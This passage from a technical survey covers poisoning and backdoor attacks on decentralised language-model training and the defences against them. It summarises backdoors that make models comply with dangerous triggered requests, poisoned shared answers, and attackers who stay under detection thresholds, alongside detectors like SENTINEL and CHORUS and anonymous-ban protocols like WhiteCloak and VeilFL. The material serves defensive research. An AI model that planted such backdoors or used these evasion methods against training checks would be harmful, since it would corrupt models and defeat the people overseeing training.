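They also tested an attacker who took part in every round. A backdoor for common inputs, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to misread as ones, worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. For rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, the success rate rose slowly, reaching 50% after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for the photographs. Honest contributors have few rare examples, so their updates hardly correct what the attacker teaches the model about them. An artificial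 trigger has the same effect, because it turns a common input into one that no honest contributor has.

More attackers also make the limit less useful. On the digits, the attack on common inputs almost always failed when attackers made up 6.6% of each round, but succeeded more than half the time when they made up 26.7%.

Bell and colleagues review several other experiments that found norm bounds effective, especially against attacks that only try to make the model worse. Lycklama and colleagues also consider the limit worthwhile, because they have in mind systems where a server picks a small random sample from hundreds of thousands of phones, so few attackers would take part round after round. This doesn't apply to a run like Covenant-72B, where each average included updates from about 17 of 24 active contributors. An attacker whose updates scored well could take part in almost every round,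 and would make up a larger share of each round than the lone attacker in these tests.

The attacker can also plant a backdoor without tampering with the update, by training on poisoned examples and following every other instruction. This worked in the tests on rare inputs, though generally less well than tampering. A check on the update's size could not detect this kind of attack.

### Recent attacks on language-model training

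Two experiments on language models show that a poisoner may barely disturb the measurements a coordinator normally watches. In pipeline-parallel training, unlike in Covenant-72B, each contributor holds only a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage. The contributor receives intermediate results, or activations, from the previous stage and passes its own to the next, while gradients travel in the opposite direction.

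*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who held one of four stages while the group fine-tuned a model of 1 billion parameters on conversations about finance. Although the attacker saw neither the original text nor the model's answers, it could plant a backdoor that made the model comply with dangerous requests containing a trigger. The share of safe responses to these requests fell from 80% to 6%. After later safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of them. The model's error on held-out finance text barely changed, so a coordinator that monitored only this error would have seen a normal run.

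In decentralised reinforcement learning, contributors need not exchange updates. They can use their copies of the model to answer practice questions, share the answers as text, and train on the ones that score well. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had one attacker share poisoned answers with three honest contributors, all using models of 1.5 billion parameters. Within 40 iterations, nearly all of the honest models' answers to maths questions contained a phrase the attacker had chosen. Other attacks made the honest models get a particular sum wrong about 90% of the time, or more than doubled the length of their answers. On programming tasks, more than half of the honest models' solutions loaded a software library the attacker had chosen.

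The automatic scoring checked only an answer's format and final result, so a poisoned answer could receive full marks, much as a poisoned update can satisfy a norm bound.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. In one, contributors check how likely their own model would be to write the same answer, which mainly suits groups where everyone has the same model. In the other, a separate language model judges each answer. The defences stopped every attack except the one that made answers longer, since a needlessly long answer can be entirely correct. The only remedy they suggest is a maximum length for each type of task.

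### Looking for suspicious updates

Defences that go beyond fixed rules usually compare a contribution with what is normal. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages of pipeline-parallel training. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it and measures how far each new signal is from this average in several ways. It flags a signal if the distance is unusual compared with the last 100 steps. Only honest contributors take part at the start of training, so that the initial average is reliable.

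Most of the tests used a model of 0.6 billion parameters and 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. SENTINEL found every attacker in most of the attacks on activations, usually within seven steps. But it caught none of the attackers who reversed the gradients or randomly flipped some of their signs. These attacks made the model only slightly worse, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that any attacker who stays below the alarm threshold can do only limited damage to training.

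The argument is sound for attackers who want to ruin the model, but it gives little reassurance about backdoors, since the one Ersoy and colleagues planted left the usual error almost unchanged. Dolatabadi and colleagues themselves list backdoors among the remaining threats.

SENTINEL also banned honest workers. In several tests, about one in nine bans was a mistake. In a test with a larger model and attackers who sent old activations, only 37.5% of the banned workers were attackers.

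*CHORUS*, the defence that Biswas and colleagues built against the refusal backdoor described earlier, tests how an update behaves. Contributors exchange adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change the behaviour of a fixed base model. Each receiver runs the adapter on prompts that include an example refusal. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even without the attacker's trigger in the prompt. A second test checks for refusal sentences that the adapter seems to have memorised. The receivers share their findings and decide the first test by majority vote.

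Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 48% to 63% of triggered prompts among the attacker's neighbours, depending on the model and data. CHORUS reduced this to at most 2.2%. It caught the attacker's adapter every time and rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of honest ones. An existing method that looks for adapters whose numbers differ from the rest rejected 34% to 37% of honest ones and missed some of the attacker's.

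An attacker that trained its adapter to pass the refusal test was fooling all three of its receivers by round 15, but the search for memorised sentences still caught it.

These are strong results for a narrow task. CHORUS looks for backdoors that cause refusals, so it would need different tests to catch a model that complies when it should refuse. Most receivers of each adapter must be honest, and one party with several identities could outvote the honest ones. Screening also made training take three to four times as long.

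### What the coordinator has to see

CHORUS needs a working copy of each adapter, which secure aggregation would hide. A sum of many adapters might still reveal that a backdoor was present, but not who had sent it. The other defences differ in what they require:

| Check | What the checker must see | What secure aggregation would do |
|---|---|---|
| Norm proofs (RoFL, ACORN, PINE) | A hidden update and a proof about it | Nothing, since the proofs work on hidden updates |
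| SENTINEL | Every signal between stages | It cannot apply here, because the next stage must read each signal |
| CHORUS | Each contributor's adapter | Hide the adapter |
| Filters on shared answers | The text of each answer | It cannot apply here, because contributors train on individual answers |
| Tests of the trained model | Only the combined model | Nothing, but the tests do not identify a contributor |

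The coordinator can always test the combined model, however well the system hides individual updates, and may find the backdoor if it knows what to look for. It then has to work out who was responsible. If the harm shows after twelve rounds with 17 updates in each, there are 204 updates to examine. A coordinator that has kept them all, with their tickets, can test them one by one and use a blacklist like BLAC to ban the sender long afterwards. With secure aggregation, it has only twelve sums, so it has to suspect everyone who contributed to a suspicious round.

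Unlinkable updates create a separate difficulty for SENTINEL and CHORUS, because both keep a record of each contributor's past behaviour.

### How false accusations add up

A detector that is right 99% of the time sounds accurate, but training runs last for many rounds. Suppose it wrongly flags an honest contributor in 1% of rounds, independently each time, and the coordinator bans anyone with three faults. Over 1,000 rounds, about two weeks at Covenant-72B's pace, an honest contributor can expect

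1,000 × 0.01 = 10

false faults. It avoids a ban only by having none, one or two. The probabilities of these are

- none: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004
- one: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.00044
- two: 499,500 × 0.01² × 0.99⁹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.00220

The probabilities of zero, one and two false faults add up to about 0.0027, so the coordinator has about a 99.7% chance of banning the honest contributor. On average, the third false fault arrives in round 300, a little over four days into the run. VeilFL also waits for a set number of faults before banning a contributor, and how much this protects honest contributors depends on how often they commit faults.

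Letting old faults expire helps a great deal. If the coordinator resets everyone's count every 20 rounds, the chance of three false faults within one such period is about 0.1%. There are 50 periods in 1,000 rounds, which gives a total risk of

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A limit on the rate of faults can work even better. Honest contributors average ten faults per 1,000 rounds, so the coordinator could ban only those who reach thirty. The table compares these rules and shows what an attacker can do under each without being banned.

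| Rule | Chance of banning an honest contributor within 1,000 rounds | Rounds needed to ban someone who commits a fault every time | Most faults possible in 1,000 rounds without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults, no expiry | 99.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Three faults, reset every 100 rounds | 56% | 3 to 5 | 20 |
| Three faults, reset every 20 rounds | 4.9% | 3 to 5 | 100 |
| Thirty faults in 1,000 rounds | About 1 in 5 million | 30 | 29 |

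Frequent resets stop a blatant attacker quickly but let a patient one commit up to 100 detected faults. The limit of thirty is much safer for honest contributors and allows a patient attacker fewer faults, but it takes longer to stop a blatant one. A coordinator could combine the two, using a short window to catch bursts of faults and a long one to limit their overall rate.

SENTINEL already has a form of expiry. A verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one, and removes one violation from the count after 100 consecutive clean steps. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a run of 100 clean steps follows only 37% of alarms. Each false alarm would add one violation to an honest worker's count, and clean runs would remove only about 0.6 on average before the next alarm, so the count would tend to rise until the verifier banned the worker. At a rate of 0.1%,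 a clean run follows 90% of alarms, and the count would stay low.

In CHORUS, a receiver stops using a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row and ejects the neighbour after three rejections within the next five rounds. It checks ejected neighbours again every ten rounds, so a mistaken ejection need not be permanent. In tests, this rule ejected no honest contributors. A ban after three rejections in total, however far apart, would have excluded about one in ten honest neighbours within 24 rounds, assuming independent false alarms at 4.7%, the highest rate that Biswas and colleagues measured.

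This leniency is unnecessary for a proof like PINE's, which almost never fails by chance. A coordinator could therefore count the two kinds of fault separately, acting on a few failed proofs but requiring far more evidence when relying on a statistical detector.

The calculations also assume that false alarms are spread randomly among contributors, but they may fall repeatedly on the same people. If only one contributor trains on Finnish, its updates will differ from the others in every round, and a detector that looks for unusual numbers may flag it nearly every time. Expiry cannot help this contributor, because new false faults replace the old ones as fast as they lapse.

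## WhiteCloak: excluding an anonymous contributor from later rounds

WhiteCloak bans contributors only for breaking rules that a machine can check. It combines ACORN's checks on hidden updates with a blacklist modelled on SNARKBlock. If an update is too large, or its masks don't match those of the other contributors, the coordinator can exclude the sender from later rounds without learning who it is. Lu and colleagues presented the system at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 as the first secure aggregation protocol that can ban contributors anonymously.

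### Three proofs about one hidden number

Every contributor has an ID, a number that must stay secret because it works as a key. An issuer checks who the contributor is, makes sure that nobody gets a second ID, and signs a commitment to the number. In each round, the contributor picks a new random number r and computes

tag = F(ID, r),

where F is a pseudorandom function, which means that its results look random to anyone who doesn't know the ID. Lu and colleagues call the tag an "anonymous credential", but it does the same job as a ticket in BLAC. The contributor sends the tag and r to the coordinator and proves three things in zero knowledge:

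- the issuer signed a commitment to the ID;
- the tag comes from this ID and r;
- the ID did not produce any of the tags on the blacklist.

As in BLAC, the blacklist stores each offender's tag and its random number, so that contributors can check their own ID against every entry.

All three proofs have to be about the same ID, because otherwise Ben could use his registered ID for the first two and an invented one for the third. WhiteCloak makes the proofs with Groth16, which is known for very short proofs, then wraps them using a technique from SNARKBlock that shows they share a hidden number. As in SNARKBlock, contributors can reuse their proofs about older blacklist entries.

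Groth16 requires someone to generate its public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs and let banned contributors back in, although this would not reveal honest contributors' identities.

### Ben's two rounds

This example of the ban uses the small numbers from earlier. Ana's ID is 3, Ben's is 7 and Chloe's is 6. The remainder when r to the power of the ID is divided by 23 stands in for F.

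In round 1, Ben picks r = 5. His tag is 5⁷ mod 23, which is 17. The coordinator checks his three proofs and lets him in, since the blacklist is empty. He exchanges masks with Ana and Chloe, who know him only as 17, and sends a masked update that is too large. ACORN's size proof fails, so the coordinator puts the pair (17, 5) on the blacklist.

In round 2, Ben picks r = 10 and gets the tag 14. The coordinator cannot link 14 to 17, but everyone must now prove that their ID does not turn 5 into 17. Ana's ID gives 5³, which is 10 mod 23, and Chloe's gives 5⁶, which is 8, so both can make the proof. Ben's ID gives 17, so he cannot make the proof and has to stay out.

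None of this would keep Ben, Ana and Chloe anonymous if they connected from their usual internet addresses. Lu and colleagues rely on a separate mixnet or Tor to hide those addresses.

### Taking Ben out of the sum

The coordinator must also remove Ben's update from round 1, which the masks make harder. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the updates 2, 5 and 1 from the earlier masking example, and that 5 is over the limit. After masking, they sent 15, 1 and −8. If the coordinator leaves out Ben's 1, the other two values add up to 7 instead of 3, the sum of Ana's and Chloe's updates. The extra 4 comes from the masks they shared with Ben, since Ana added 10 and Chloe subtracted 6.

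Contributors prepare for this by splitting the secret seeds of their masks into shares and giving them to one another. A set number of shares is enough to rebuild a seed. The honest contributors hand over their shares of Ben's seeds, and the coordinator recomputes the two masks and subtracts the 4.

The same procedure could expose Ben's update. Each contributor also adds a personal mask, and a coordinator that knows both that mask and the shared ones can read the update. ACORN checks the size proofs before it recovers any masks. In Lu and colleagues' overview of WhiteCloak, however, the coordinator first computes the total, which requires everyone's personal masks, and then recovers the offender's shared masks. They say that the removal reveals neither the message nor the keys, but in this order it could reveal both, and a hospital that broke the limit by accident could reasonably object.

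Some aggregation protocols save time by keeping the same seeds for many rounds. Ben's seeds then belong to an old tag, and the coordinator doesn't know which one. To exclude him, the coordinator can ask everyone to prove that their old and new tags come from the same ID and that the new one is not blacklisted, then remove the seeds of anyone who can't. This links each honest contributor's two tags, so they all need new seeds afterwards. Alternatively, each contributor can make an extra tag just for this proof, so the tag on their update stays unlinked. The second method suits rounds with few offenders.

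WhiteCloak can also identify contributors who use a wrong mask. As in ACORN-robust, both partners commit to the mask they share. If the commitments differ, both must reveal their number, and the other contributors rebuild the true mask from their shares to see who lied. If both partners lie in the same way, their masks still cancel and do no harm. According to Bell and colleagues, ACORN-robust can already identify such cheats, though Lu and colleagues claim it cannot. WhiteCloak's new feature is that it can identify them among anonymous contributors.

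### What the ban costs

Lu and colleagues measured running times on a desktop computer, with 500 contributors, 25 new offenders and 25 tags already on the ban list. The times are for the slowest contributor in one round.

| Training task | Parameters | Time with ACORN, including training | Time added by WhiteCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 6.65 s | 1.42 s |
| Small photographs, smaller model | 62,000 | 18.81 s | 1.42 s |
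| Small photographs, larger model | 273,000 | 100.33 s | 1.53 s |
| Shakespeare's texts | 818,000 | 519.92 s | 1.77 s |

The 519.92 seconds for Shakespeare include 284.16 seconds of ordinary training. WhiteCloak adds 0.34% to the total, or 0.75% if training is left out. It also adds 35.68 KB to the 29.12 MB that each contributor sends. (The introduction to the paper gives 0.03 KB for the digits, but the results show that this should be 0.03 MB.)

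The proofs about the blacklist took 0.76 seconds in all four tasks because they don't depend on the model. Removing the offenders' updates took longer with larger models, rising from 0.66 seconds with 62,000 parameters to 1.01 seconds with 818,000. If the time kept rising at this rate, removal would take about nine hours for a model as large as Covenant-72B. This is a rough extrapolation, but nine hours is short compared with the nine months that ACORN's own proof would take on a laptop.

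A long blacklist could be more of a problem. The time to make a new proof grows with the number of new entries, and the time to combine and check proofs grows with the number of rounds in which somebody was banned. Lu and colleagues usually combined 16 proofs, but a run that banned someone in each of a thousand rounds would need about a thousand. The coordinator could merge old lists into bigger ones, but then everyone would have to make new proofs for the merged lists.

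The largest model in these tests had fewer than a million parameters. Covenant-72B is 88,000 times as large, and a trillion-parameter model would be more than a million times as large. The tests didn't measure the delay from Tor or a mixnet, and they didn't include poisoning. Lu and colleagues reason that WhiteCloak must resist attacks as well as ACORN does because it uses the same checks. As with ACORN, a poisoner who stays within the size limit passes those checks, and so never gets onto the blacklist.

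### Counting faults under changing tags

So far, Ben was banned after one fault. WhiteCloak can also allow several faults before a ban, using a series of blacklists. A first fault puts a contributor on the level 1 blacklist, a second on level 2, and so on up to level q, the only level that leads to a ban.

Suppose q is 2. Ben's first fault puts tag 17 on level 1, and he can still take part in round 2, where he sends another oversized update under tag 14. The coordinator has to decide whether 14 belongs on level 1 or level 2. In the main text, Lu and colleagues describe this as a search of the lower levels, where the pair will already be if this is a repeat offence. But 14 is a new tag and the coordinator will find only 17, so a search cannot show that Ben has offended before.

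WhiteCloak's appendix gives a method that distinguishes repeat offenders from first-time offenders. The coordinator asks the owner of tag 14 to prove that they are not already on level 1. A first-time offender can prove this and goes on level 1. Ben is already on level 1, so he can't give the proof and goes on level 2.

This requires the offender's help, and Ben might disconnect. Lu and colleagues set no rule for this case. If the coordinator treats silence as a first offence, Ben can keep breaking the rules indefinitely, so it would have to treat silence as a final offence. That is technically easy, because putting 14 on level 2 bans Ben whether he cooperates or not. But a contributor's failing machine might send one bad update and crash before it could answer, and the contributor would be banned for a first mistake.

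Counting can also reveal that two updates came from the same person, which WhiteCloak is supposed to hide. If 17 is the only tag on level 1 and the owner of 14 can't prove that 17 isn't theirs, the coordinator knows that both tags belong to the same person. If there are five tags on level 1, it knows only that the owner of 14 also owns one of those five. Contributors without any faults are unaffected, but someone who makes two honest mistakes may have those two updates linked.

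BLACR avoids both problems because contributors privately add up their own entries when they next want to take part. An offender gains nothing by disconnecting, since they must still count those entries when they return. However, the proof requires more computation for everyone in every round. With q set to 1, WhiteCloak needs no counting, but a single mistake is then enough to exclude a contributor.

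An experiment with 100 contributors and q = 2 doesn't show whether the counting works. Nine different contributors offend in the first two batches, and one of them is banned in the second. That leaves eight with a single fault, yet the third batch consists of nine repeat offenders. The numbers were probably set in advance to measure running times.

### What the issuer knows

The tags protect a contributor only if nobody else knows its ID. But Lu and colleagues write that each contributor "presents a unique ID" to the issuer, which records it. Their definition of anonymity mentions only the coordinator and other contributors, so it doesn't rule out the issuer identifying people.

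An issuer that knows the IDs can easily identify the sender of any update if the coordinator passes on the tag and random number that came with it. The issuer combines the random number with each of the 500 registered IDs and sees which one gives the tag. This also works for updates from old rounds if the coordinator has kept the tags.

For banned contributors, the issuer doesn't need the coordinator's help, because the blacklist goes to everyone. The issuer could also frame Ana by signing a new commitment to her ID, using it to make a valid tag, and sending an oversized update. Ana couldn't then prove that the blacklisted tag isn't hers.

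Guessable IDs would be worse still. If the ID were a ten-digit phone number, a coordinator testing a million numbers per second could try them all in less than three hours without the issuer's help.

Lu and colleagues suggest that several issuers could share the job if nobody trusts a single one. This makes it harder to issue false IDs, but if a contributor shows its ID to all of them, more parties can recognise its tags. A better solution is to hide the ID from the issuer, which only signs a commitment and doesn't need to see what is inside. SNARKBlock already does this by letting users pick their own random key. VeilFL does it too, and Mishra and colleagues prove that its contributors stay anonymous even if an attacker has all the issuer's records and everything that one of the two servers sees. The issuer can still limit each person to one ID by signing only one commitment per account.

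The description of the keys is also somewhat unclear. Lu and colleagues describe a key pair made when each client registers, and list its public half among the values the coordinator sees. A different key for each contributor would identify them in every round, so the signatures have to be checked with a single key that belongs to the issuer. The full protocol in the appendix suggests that this is what they intend.

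### Many tags in one round

Even if an honest issuer gives Ben only one ID, he can submit more than one update per round. He picks the random number himself, so he can make twenty tags from the same ID, and all twenty will pass the three proofs. To the coordinator he looks like twenty contributors. Because the size limit applies to each update separately, he gets twenty times the influence he should have without breaking a rule that could get him banned.

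Letting the round determine the random number, as suggested earlier for BLAC, would fix this. Each ID would then have only one possible tag per round, and the coordinator would notice if the tag appeared twice. The extra tags for removing old seeds would need a separate number, also determined by the round. WhiteCloak's tags would then be round pseudonyms like those in VeilFL.

### Unblocking, appeals and a dishonest coordinator

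Lu and colleagues expect some bans to be mistakes. They propose to adjust the number of permitted faults during the run with the formula

new q = q + a × (observed false-positive rate − target rate),

where a determines how quickly q changes. If too many honest contributors are being flagged, q goes up. The difficulty is measuring the false-positive rate, since a coordinator that knew which faults were false would not need to count them.

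Bans can also end automatically after a set time if the contributor has committed no further faults. This rule covers only the final level. Faults on the lower levels do not expire, so an honest contributor who has occasional accidents would still move towards a ban over a long run. If those faults remain after the ban ends, one more could put the contributor straight back on the final level.

Removing entries from this kind of blacklist can require a lot of computation. *ShadowBlock* (2025), a later design, criticises SNARKBlock because deleting a single entry forces all remaining users to make new proofs. Automatic unblocking should cause less trouble in WhiteCloak, which keeps a separate list for each round. All entries on a list expire together, so contributors can drop their proof for that list. But a successful appeal removes only one entry, so everyone else has to redo their proof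 for that round.

To appeal, a contributor resubmits its original proof with a hash that it sent at the time, which shows that the proof has not been changed. The coordinator checks the proof again and lifts the ban if it is valid. An appeal can therefore correct the coordinator's errors, but it does not help a contributor whose faulty machine sent an oversized update, because the proof will fail again.

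The coordinator also decides the appeal, which is acceptable only because Lu and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol. It may try to learn who people are, but it doesn't lie about whether a proof failed. For a coordinator that might lie, they sketch in an appendix a public record kept jointly by the issuer, the coordinator and the contributors. Contributors post their proofs there, and the coordinator posts its calculations and verdicts, so that anyone can check whether a ban was justified. They leave full protection against a dishonest coordinator to future work. Even with such a record, they say, a dishonest coordinator could not be trusted to remove updates from the sum. The contributors could confirm that someone had broken a rule, but they would have to leave that person's masks untouched.

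## VeilFL: linking repeated faults before naming anyone

WhiteCloak shuts out an offender without anyone learning who it is, whereas VeilFL can eventually identify a repeat offender. It first shows that several faults came from the same unknown contributor, and reveals who that is only after a set number of faults, q. Mishra and colleagues intend it for a consortium whose members may want to hide when they take part, but which may have to act if one of them keeps breaking the rules.

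### What a contributor registers and sends

Two aggregators share the coordinator's job. PINE, which checks the size of split updates, gives each aggregator one random-looking share of an update, so neither can read the update alone. An issuer gives out credentials and keeps a private directory of members. A tracing committee can link faults, and an identification committee with different members can help find a name. Faults and openings go into a public log that allows additions but no deletions.

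Each committee has a secret key, split among its members so that nobody knows all of it. If the keys are y and z, the matching public keys are Y = gʸ and K = gᶻ, where g is a public group element.

When Ana joins, she picks a secret number u and gives the issuer J = Kᵘ. She proves in zero knowledge that the credential she requests contains the same u. The issuer checks that no other account has this J, then records J next to her name in the directory. She must use the same J when she renews her credential, so renewing doesn't clear her past faults.

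With every update, Ana sends both aggregators the following:

- her round pseudonym, N = H(round)ᵘ;
- a tracing pair, (R, S) = (gʳ, gᵘ × Yʳ), with a new random r each time;
- hashes of the two private messages that carry her shares;
- her disguised BBS credential, with a proof that ties all of this together.

The tracing pair is an encrypted copy of gᵘ, which Mishra and colleagues call her tracing handle. The factor Yʳ hides the handle. The tracing committee can remove this factor because Rʸ = gʳʸ = Yʳ, but to anyone else S looks random. The proof guarantees that the credential, the pseudonym and the tracing pair all contain the same u. Without the proof, Ben could encrypt a random number, and the committee would recover a handle that belonged to nobody.

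The aggregators receive different messages, and the hashes show that these belong to the same update. Separate credential proofs would show only that each message came from a member. Each message also includes a random string, which stops an aggregator from guessing what the other received and checking the guess against the public hash.

### Duplicates and rejections

VeilFL recognises only two kinds of fault. One is a duplicate, which occurs when two different updates in a round carry the same pseudonym. The aggregators then discard every update with that pseudonym before running PINE, and the log records one fault, even if Ben sent a hundred updates. Anyone can use the public parts to check that the two proofs are valid and the pseudonyms match.

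Resending an identical copy is harmless. But suppose Ana's computer crashes just after sending, and she prepares the update again with new random numbers. If both versions arrive in full, they count as a duplicate, so contributors should keep a copy of what they have sent.

A rejection occurs when PINE finds that an update is too large. Both aggregators sign a statement saying so. The log cannot repeat the check without the private messages, so the two signatures are the only evidence. If one signature is missing or the aggregators lose their connection, there is no fault.

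Honest contributors are well protected from accidental faults of this kind. PINE's proof occasionally fails for an update within the limit, but the failure occurs on the contributor's own machine before it sends anything. Tampering with Ana's messages in transit can't give her a fault either, because the aggregators ignore an update unless both messages match their hashes.

### Ben's three faults

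This example of the whole process uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 4. The tracing committee's key is y = 2, so Y = 4² = 16. The identification committee's key is z = 9, so K = 4⁹, which is 13. Ben's secret is 7, as before, and the issuer has entered J = 13⁷, which is 9, next to his name. The limit q is 3.

| Round | Ben's pseudonym | Tracing pair | What happens | Faults under handle 8 |
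|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | (18, 16) | PINE rejects his update | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | (12, 2) | He sends two updates | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | (6, 12) | The aggregators accept his update | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | (13, 18) | PINE rejects his update | 3 |

In round 1, Ben picked r = 3, which gave him R = 4³ = 18 and S = 4⁷ × 16³ = 8 × 2 = 16. To open the pair, the tracing committee needs 18², but no member knows the exponent 2. Its three members hold the shares 3, 4 and 5, and any two are enough. The first two raise 18 to their shares and publish the results, 13 and 4, with proofs that they used the right shares. Because 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, the log can compute 18² as 13² / 4 = 8 / 4 = 2. It then divides S by 2 to get 16 / 2 = 8, Ben's handle.

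The log now has one fault under handle 8. The issuer can't look this up, since its directory lists Ben under 9.

The duplicate in round 2 leads to the same handle. The committee opens only one of the two tracing pairs for this fault. Nobody opens the pair from round 3, so the log doesn't show that Ben took part. After the rejection in round 4, handle 8 has three faults.

The members of the identification committee check all three records, then each raise 8 to their share of z. Combining the results gives 8⁹, which is 9, and the issuer finds Ben's name next to 9. This works because Uᶻ = gᵘᶻ = Kᵘ = J, where U is the handle gᵘ.

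Ben's accepted update stays private even now. Mishra and colleagues prove that an attacker with the tracing handles and directory entries of two contributors still can't tell which of them sent an unopened update. But a contributor's faulty updates are publicly linked from the second fault on. An honest contributor who submitted two faulty updates by accident would have those two linked as well, though not the rest.

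The limit of three is a rule for the committee members, and the mathematics doesn't enforce it. They could have computed 8⁹ after Ben's first fault, so Mishra and colleagues rely on enough of them refusing to do so. Individual faults don't expire. Everyone's count goes back to zero only when the run adopts a new policy, for example with a new committee or a different q.

### What the prototype's timings cover

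Mishra and colleagues timed VeilFL on a laptop, using a single processor thread:

| Operation | Median time |
|---|---|
| Creating a submission | 2.11 ms |
| Verifying one submission | 3.01 ms |
| Verifying one of a batch of 1,000 | 1.86 ms |
| Opening a tracing pair, with 2 of 3 members | 1.85 ms |
| Opening a tracing pair, with 5 of 9 members | 3.97 ms |
| Finding the directory entry, with 2 of 3 members | 1.80 ms |
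| Finding the directory entry, with 5 of 9 members | 4.27 ms |

VeilFL adds 1,248 bytes to each update, or 624 for each of the two aggregators, consisting of a 608-byte public part and a 16-byte random string. At these speeds, an aggregator could check the credentials of Covenant-72B's 24 contributors in less than a tenth of a second.

The times leave out PINE, networking, storage and training. They are for updates with only 1,000 entries, but the credential proof stays the same size for any model and only the hashing takes longer. The size of the shares is a bigger obstacle. In the test, the larger private message took 16,000 bytes, or 16 bytes per entry. At that rate, a full update for a model of Covenant-72B's size would be about 1,150 GB, and uploading it at 110 Mb/s would take almost a day.

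### Knowing Ben's name does not keep him out

Mishra and colleagues explain how to find Ben's name but not how to exclude him. In round 5 he still has a valid credential, and the aggregators can't recognise him. They know his handle, gᵘ, but they would have to tell whether a new pseudonym, H(round)ᵘ, contains the same u, which is infeasible under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. His directory entry doesn't help, because the anonymity proof already assumes the attacker has it. This protection keeps an honest contributor's later updates private after an accident, but it also covers Ben's.

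A ban therefore seems to need an extra step, which the renewal rules allow but the paper doesn't spell out. Each round requires credentials from a particular issuer key, so once the issuer knows Ben's name, it can refuse to renew his credential, which shuts him out when the current key expires. To exclude him sooner, the issuer could switch to a new key before the next round, but everyone else would then have to renew. Enrolment takes the issuer 0.77 ms of computing per person, so even 500 renewals should take it less than half a second. But contributors renew under their own names, and only those who have renewed can take part, so if six people renew before the next round, each update in that round has an anonymity set of six.

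The issuer can't refuse Ben's renewal before the committees have named him, because it can't match handle 8 to an account. It could ask everyone who renews to prove that their handle isn't 8, but Ben would have just logged in under his own name, so failing the proof would identify him.

Contributors would instead have to send the proof with their anonymous updates. Each would show that their gᵘ differs from every banned handle, using the same kind of inequality proof as BLAC. Ana's handle is 4³, which is 18, so she could prove that it isn't 8. Ben couldn't, and nobody would need to know his name. Each banned contributor would take up one entry on the list, however many faults they had committed. Going by BLAC's timings from 2007, a list of 25 entries would add about 0.05 seconds to a contributor's work. EPID already relies on this kind of proof, and *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*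 (Jeudy and Sanders, 2025) reports that it is used in billions of security chips.

With this addition, VeilFL could ban people anonymously after three faults, without the identification committee. However, the addition would change the protocol and would need its own security proof.

An authority could instead check every update as it arrives. Slamanig, Spreitzer and Unterluggauer (2016) argue in *Linking-Based Revocation for Group Signatures* that designers of group signatures have been too anxious to avoid authorities that must always be online. In VeilFL, the tracing committee could open each new tracing pair and compare the handle with those of banned contributors. But this would also link all of the honest contributors' updates, which VeilFL is meant to prevent, and its rules forbid the committee to open anything except a confirmed fault.

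### Choosing between WhiteCloak and VeilFL

| | WhiteCloak | VeilFL |
|---|---|---|
| Response to repeated faults | Excludes the contributor without a name | Links the faults, then names the contributor |
| Who counts the faults | The coordinator, with the offender's help | The tracing committee and the log, without the offender's help |
| Several updates from one contributor in a round | Pass unnoticed | Count as a fault, and none enters the sum |
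| Removing a bad update | Other contributors help to rebuild its masks | The aggregators leave out its shares |
| Who must follow the rules | The coordinator and the issuer | Both aggregators, the issuer, the log and enough members of each committee |
| Extra time per contributor | 1.42 to 1.77 s | 2.11 ms |
| Extra data per contributor | 35.68 KB | 1.25 KB |

The two systems' figures cover different work. Lu and colleagues' figures include proofs about a blacklist with 25 entries and the removal of offenders' updates, whereas VeilFL has no blacklist to check. Some of the gap also comes from the type of proof, because WhiteCloak uses a general-purpose proof system while VeilFL proves a few equations directly.

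VeilFL counts repeated faults more reliably than WhiteCloak. Ben can avoid WhiteCloak's count by disconnecting, but in VeilFL he has already sent the encrypted handle with his update.

Whether a name is useful depends on the run. A group of hospitals could phone the member, find out that a machine was faulty, or enforce a contract. The issuer of an open run like Covenant-72B would know contributors only by a blockchain ID, so looking up Ben's entry would give it just another pseudonym. An anonymous ban, which WhiteCloak provides, is more useful for such a run.

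Neither system can act against a poisoner who stays within the size limit. In VeilFL, only updates that never reached the model count as faults. If a backdoor turns up weeks later, the update that planted it will have been accepted, and the committee is not allowed to open accepted updates.

### Trusting the aggregators and committees

Mishra and colleagues set aside sybil registration, credential lending and network data. They also assume that the aggregators don't collude, that the issuer and the log follow the rules, and that attackers control too few members of either committee to open anything.

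Two colluding aggregators could add their shares and read every update. They could also sign false rejections, which nobody could disprove. They wouldn't know which updates were Ana's, but they could reject all updates in three rounds, and the committees would then name everyone who had taken part in all three. They couldn't fake a duplicate, because that takes a second proof made with Ana's secret.

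A corrupt majority of a 5-of-9 tracing committee would be just as dangerous. With one aggregator's records, five members could open every tracing pair the aggregator kept and link each contributor's updates back to the start of the policy. If enough members of the identification committee joined them, they could also work out the directory entries, and the issuer could supply the names. They could do all this without leaving a trace in the log.

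### PAPR: naming people only in public

PAPR, short for "publicly auditable privacy revocation", is designed to prevent secret openings of this kind. In *Publicly Accountable Privacy Revocation*, Brorsson and Stankovski Wagner (2020) objected that authorities with the power to unmask anonymous users were not accountable to the public. Brorsson, David and colleagues (2023) presented the full design in *PAPR*. Users split their identity information among a randomly chosen committee of other users, and the authority doesn't know who the members are. To reach them, it has to post a request on a public bulletin board, where auditors can see whose credential it wants to open.

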